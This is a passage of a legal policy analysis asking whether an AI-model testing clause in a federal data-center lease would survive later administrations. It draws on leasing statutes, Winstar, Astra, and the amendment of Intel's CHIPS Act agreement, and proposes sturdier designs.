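| Energy waives the duty | Energy's, and Alder's too if the lease says so | Suspended or gone | Continues only if Alder is willing |
| Energy and Alder amend the lease | Both | Gone or weaker | Continues only if Alder is willing |
| Commerce stops testing or loses its staff | Nobody's | In force | Stops |
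| Alder refuses a test | Nobody's, but Energy can treat it as a breach | In force | Stops unless Energy acts |

An amendment is the most likely of these. The Energy Department would probably have reopened the lease anyway, because the lease would also have required Alder to buy new clean power. Once the two sides were renegotiating, Alder's lawyers could have asked to drop the testing clause too. Officials generally cannot give up a valuable government right for nothing, but they might have accepted something small in return, such as slightly higher rent or backup power for a nearby laboratory.

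Alder might not have asked to be released from the clause. Five developers had voluntary testing agreements by May 2026, and if Alder had been one of them, the clause would have been a small burden. It might also have worried that asking would look bad to customers.

If Energy had ignored the clause, the lease would have had an advantage over an executive order. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), the contract behind the chip subsidy, provides that a delay in using a right does not waive it. With the same wording in Alder's lease, the clause would have survived four years without enforcement, and the next president could have started enforcing it on the first day. A president who wanted to restore a revoked order would have to write a new one, and could not add its terms to an existing lease without the tenant's consent. This is the best argument for putting a testing condition in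 a contract, but it holds only if nobody amends the contract in the meantime.

Clause (v) requires Alder only to sign a memorandum, so if Commerce later withdrew from it, Alder could argue that it had already met the lease term. Energy could require Alder to keep a memorandum in force throughout the lease, but Alder could not do that alone, so the lease would also need to say what happens if Commerce refuses to sign.

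If Alder refused an evaluation, that would test how much Energy cared about the clause. The dispute process might also be too slow. Under the agreement with Intel, either side may have to wait 180 days before taking a dispute to court, and most of the department's penalties are on hold in the meantime. If Alder's lease copied this process, Alder could refuse an evaluation, start a dispute and release its model months before Energy could impose most penalties.

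### What the leasing statutes allow

Military leases fall under 10 U.S.C. 2667, *Leases*, which lets the secretary of a military department lease land on terms that the secretary thinks will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. That standard is broad enough to allow a lease with or without a testing clause.

By default, a lease under the statute can last no more than five years and must let the secretary revoke it at any time. The secretary can waive either requirement after deciding that doing so promotes the national defense or serves the public interest. A data center company would almost certainly need both waivers, because few lenders would finance a building that could lose its site at any time. In a 2022 law, Congress required guidance on when a lease of more than 25 years is appropriate.

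These waivers would do more to protect the tenant than to protect the testing clause. Under a five-year revocable lease, a president who wanted testing could threaten to revoke the lease or refuse to renew it, while a president who opposed testing could drop the clause at the next renewal. Under a 25-year lease that the government cannot revoke at will, Energy or the Army could evict Alder only for reasons in the lease, whoever is president. If refusing an evaluation is not one of those reasons, Alder would risk little by refusing.

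Section 2667 also offers a way to make testing harder to drop. A tenant must pay at least fair market value but can pay partly in kind, including with services "relating to activities that will occur on the leased property". The Army might count Alder's cooperation with evaluations as part of its rent. If a later secretary removed the testing duty, the Army would have to collect something else of equal value. No military department is known to have tried this, and a secretary could get around it by deciding that the evaluations were worth almost nothing.

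The Department of Energy has its own leasing powers. Under 42 U.S.C. 2201, part of the Atomic Energy Act, it can lease out property it holds for its work under that law, and the provision sets no maximum term. Under 42 U.S.C. 7256, it can lease land that it does not currently need at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring. Those leases can run for ten years, with an option to renew for longer if the secretary finds that renewal would promote national security or the public interest. As with military leases, the secretary has wide discretion over the terms.

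None of the three statutes mentions evaluating a tenant's AI models. A secretary can probably include a testing clause under any of them, but would not violate them by leaving it out or agreeing to remove it.

### When the government pays for breaking a contract

Companies have good legal protection when the government breaks a contract with them. The leading case came out of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Regulators had persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by promising that the buyers could count goodwill, an intangible asset, toward the capital they had to hold. Congress changed the capital rules in 1989, and some of the buyers no longer met them.

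In *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. Congress was free to change the rules, but the government had to pay for the promises it could no longer keep. Fed Circuit Blog's *United States v. Winstar Corp* gives the holding as "the terms assigning the risk of regulatory change to the Government are enforceable".

One of the government's two special defenses was the unmistakability doctrine, under which courts do not read a contract as giving up a sovereign power unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Justice David Souter wrote in the main opinion that the doctrine did not apply, because paying damages would not stop Congress from regulating.

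The other defense was the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects the government when a public and general act, such as a law that applies to everyone, happens to prevent it from keeping a contract. Souter rejected this too because the 1989 law had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own promises, but fewer justices joined that part of his opinion. The Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar* recounts that Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but wrote separately, joined by two other justices. The case therefore has no single majority opinion on how far these defenses reach.

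If Trump's officials had evicted Alder without a reason the lease allowed, Alder could have sued for damages. But *Winstar* would not have helped keep the testing clause, because testing was a duty Alder owed to the government. If the government had stopped asking for evaluations, Alder would have lost nothing and had no reason to sue.

A badly written lease could even make stronger testing more expensive for the government later. Suppose Energy limits evaluations to 30 days per model and promises to compensate Alder if the law requires more. Congress then requires 90 days of testing for every large developer. Alder would have to obey the new law, but under *Winstar* the government might owe it damages. Without that promise, the government would have a good sovereign acts defense, because the law would apply to all large developers, not just its own tenants.

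### Whether an outsider could enforce the clause

If Energy and Alder both wanted to ignore the clause, someone else would have to sue to enforce it. A nearby city, an advocacy group, or a competitor that had itself accepted testing might try.

*Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011) is a discouraging precedent for them. Drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the Department of Health and Human Services that capped the prices they could charge certain clinics and hospitals. Santa Clara County in California, which ran some of these facilities, sued manufacturers for overcharging. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the county. The agreements contained no negotiated terms and only repeated duties from a statute. Congress had left enforcement of that statute to the department, so the county could not enforce the same duties by suing over the contract.

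Alder's clause is different because no statute required it, so a court would not have to treat the case the same way. But outsiders would still need to show that Energy and Alder meant to give them a right to enforce the lease. Courts usually presume the government does not intend this when it signs a contract that benefits the general public. Santa Clara County could also point to money it had lost, while a resident who felt less safe because nobody had tested a model might not have the concrete injury that federal courts require.

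Officials can also rule out such suits in advance. Section 10.20 of the agreement with Intel gives anyone who is not a party to it no "legal or equitable right or remedy", and a lease could easily include the same sentence.

Outsiders could instead sue the Department of Energy for failing to enforce the clause. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, unless Congress has given the agency standards to follow. The leasing statutes contain no such standards for model testing.

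### What happened to Intel's conditions

Intel's agreement resembles Alder's lease in several ways. Biden's officials signed it 56 days before Trump took office. It attached conditions to federal support for large technology facilities, and it was a binding contract that neither side could change alone.

The subsidy came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that pays companies to make semiconductors in the United States. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the securities regulator, the Commerce Department promised up to $7.8 billion for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, and $65 million for workforce programs. The department would pay in stages as Intel reached agreed milestones. If Intel seriously breached the agreement, the department could withhold payments, impose new conditions or demand its money back.

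On August 22, 2025, the department agreed to consider Intel's obligations discharged "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable law", according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). In return, Intel promised shares equal to about a tenth of the company and warrants to buy more. Five days later, the two sides signed Intel's *Implementing Amendment to Direct Funding Agreement* (2025). Intel received $5.7 billion that day, so the department also gave up its simplest remedy, withholding the money.

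The table tracks the main conditions, using the 2024 filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the amendment, and the CHIPS Act in the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*.

| Condition | November 2024 | After August 2025 | Basis in statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones before each payment | Required | Removed | Target dates for starting and finishing projects, but no payment milestones |
| Sharing of high profits | Up to 75 percent of the award for each project | Removed | None known |
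| Research spending in the US | At least $35 billion from 2024 to 2028 | Not among the terms kept | None known |
| Workforce policies | Several commitments | Removed, except where the law requires them | Companies must make commitments to qualify |
| Share buybacks | General limits | Only a ban on using CHIPS Act money | Yes, the ban on using CHIPS Act money |
| Changes of control | Limits on most large takeovers | Limits only for prohibited buyers and foreign entities of concern | Foreign entities of concern cannot receive awards |
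| Expansion in China and other countries of concern | Restricted | Kept | Ten-year restriction |
| Joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Restricted | Kept | Full repayment for violations that raise security concerns |

Most of the conditions that survived have a basis in the CHIPS Act, and the department dropped most of those its officials had added. Share buybacks are the clearest example. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote that Intel had agreed to generally refrain from buybacks for five years, but that she understood the new terms to ban only buybacks made with CHIPS Act money. That narrower ban matches section 102(g) of the 2022 act, as the Office of Senator Baldwin describes it. The narrower ban is also much easier to satisfy, because Intel can spend the subsidy on factories and use its other cash for buybacks.

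But being required by statute did not protect every condition. Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to set completion dates for every project and to recover money progressively if a company missed them. The secretary may waive the recovery only after formally finding that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the causes of the delay, and must notify Congress. Intel did not include these dates among the requirements it said would continue. It is not publicly clear whether the department considered them met, waived them or still expects Intel to comply.

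Congress required companies to show commitments to workers and communities when they applied, but the section does not clearly require them to keep those commitments after signing. Intel, for example, had planned to spend $5 million of its workforce award on childcare near its plants. A testing statute written the same way could lead a company to promise evaluations in its application and then negotiate out of them once it had the land.

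Intel's case differs from Alder's in ways that might have helped the testing clause. Intel was struggling financially and had billions of dollars to gain from the new deal, while Alder would only have escaped an inconvenience. The government wanted Intel's shares but might have wanted nothing from Alder. Testing also had supporters among national-security officials by 2026, unlike profit sharing or childcare. The department kept the security restrictions in Intel's award and did not release the company from its separate obligations under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for defense. Alder's clause might have survived too if officials had seen it as a security measure. Intel's award is also only one example, and the department may have treated other companies differently.

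Even Intel's release may not be final. Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch could later find all or part of the deal unauthorized or void. A future administration could argue on that basis for restoring the old conditions, but it would be asking a court to undo a deal after Intel had handed over its shares.

### Designs that might hold better

Officials could have made Alder's lease stronger in several ways. The table compares five designs by whether Energy and Alder could agree to remove them and whether they would help if the Commerce Department stopped testing.

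| Design | Could Energy and Alder remove it? | Would it help if Commerce stopped testing? |
|---|---|---|
| A named successor to the testing office | Yes | Only if the successor had staff and wanted to test |
| Notice to Congress of waivers | Yes, unless a statute requires it | No |
| Publication of the terms | Yes, but readers would already know the original terms | Not directly |
| Testing by an outside body | Yes, unless the outside body must also consent | Yes |
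| A statutory requirement | No | Only if the statute also provides for testers |

Naming a successor is the easiest improvement. As printed in the Federal Register, clause (v) does not provide for a change in AISI's name or a transfer of its work. A lease could have given the evaluation right to the Secretary of Commerce and to any federal office that later took over frontier model testing. This would have prevented arguments over AISI's two name changes and over whether a security agency could take CAISI's place. It would not have given the successor more staff, and a successor with different priorities might have tested only for cyberattacks.

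The CHIPS Act's waiver rule for delayed projects is a model for notifying Congress, and the agreement with Intel applies the same rule to changes in the dates when the department can recover money. A similar rule for testing would force an official to give a written reason. But it would not apply if the government just stopped asking for tests, which is the easiest way to end testing. A better rule would require an annual report on how many evaluations the government requested and completed at each site. Congress could still ignore the report, especially if the president's party controlled both chambers.

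According to PolicyRisk, the military must already report to Congress's Armed Services Committees before it leases out land worth more than $750,000 a year. That report might alert members to a testing clause, but they would also need to hear if officials removed the clause five years later.

Publishing a lease helps people outside the government notice when its terms change. Warren could object to Intel's new terms within a week of the amendment because Intel, as a listed company, had to disclose them to investors. A privately owned tenant might have no such duty, so the lease should require publication, including of later amendments. Companies would still want to keep some details secret, as Intel did with its profit-sharing percentages. Publicity also has limited effect once a deal is done, and Warren sent her letter on September 3, seven days after Intel received its money.

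Adding an outside evaluator would probably do more to keep testing going than any other change officials could make without Congress. The lease could require Alder to pay an approved university laboratory or nonprofit to test its models whenever Commerce did not. If the evaluator also signed the lease, or a separate agreement attached to it, Energy and Alder might need its consent to drop the testing clause. This would address the lease's main weakness, that its only two parties can agree to ignore the testing duty.

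Government lawyers would probably resist giving a private organization a veto over a federal lease. An evaluator that depended on Alder's fees might also become lenient, and one without security clearances could not run classified tests for nuclear or cyber risks. The Energy Department could reduce the risk of leniency by choosing the evaluator itself and collecting the fee through the rent, but a later secretary could then choose a more lenient evaluator.

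A statute is the only one of the five that Energy and Alder could not remove by agreement. Congress could forbid the departments to lease land for frontier data centers unless the lease requires evaluations throughout its term and makes refusal a ground for eviction. The Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) put the act's foreign-expansion limits into a regulation as well, and companies also had to accept them in a binding agreement. A testing condition set in statute, regulation and contract in the same way would be much harder to remove than clause (v). Intel's agreement also keeps most of its foreign-activity rules in force after the agreement ends, and a similar term in a lease would be useful for a model that a tenant trains just before it leaves.

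Even this design depends on the officials who carry it out. When a company plans a forbidden expansion, the CHIPS Act lets the secretary negotiate measures to reduce the security risk and then waive repayment. Congress also exempted the secretary's work on the expansion limits from the usual law on court review of agency decisions, so outsiders would struggle to challenge a weak settlement. A testing statute with similar wording would leave the secretary free to settle for very little. Putting a lease requirement in a statute would not make it easier for outsiders to sue either, because under *Astra* a court could treat their claim as an attempt to enforce the statute itself. Congress would have to give them an explicit right to sue.

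A hostile administration could also comply on paper. It could define frontier data centers so narrowly that few leases qualified, or accept a one-day evaluation. It could request no money for testing from Congress, or stop leasing federal land to AI companies and let them build elsewhere.
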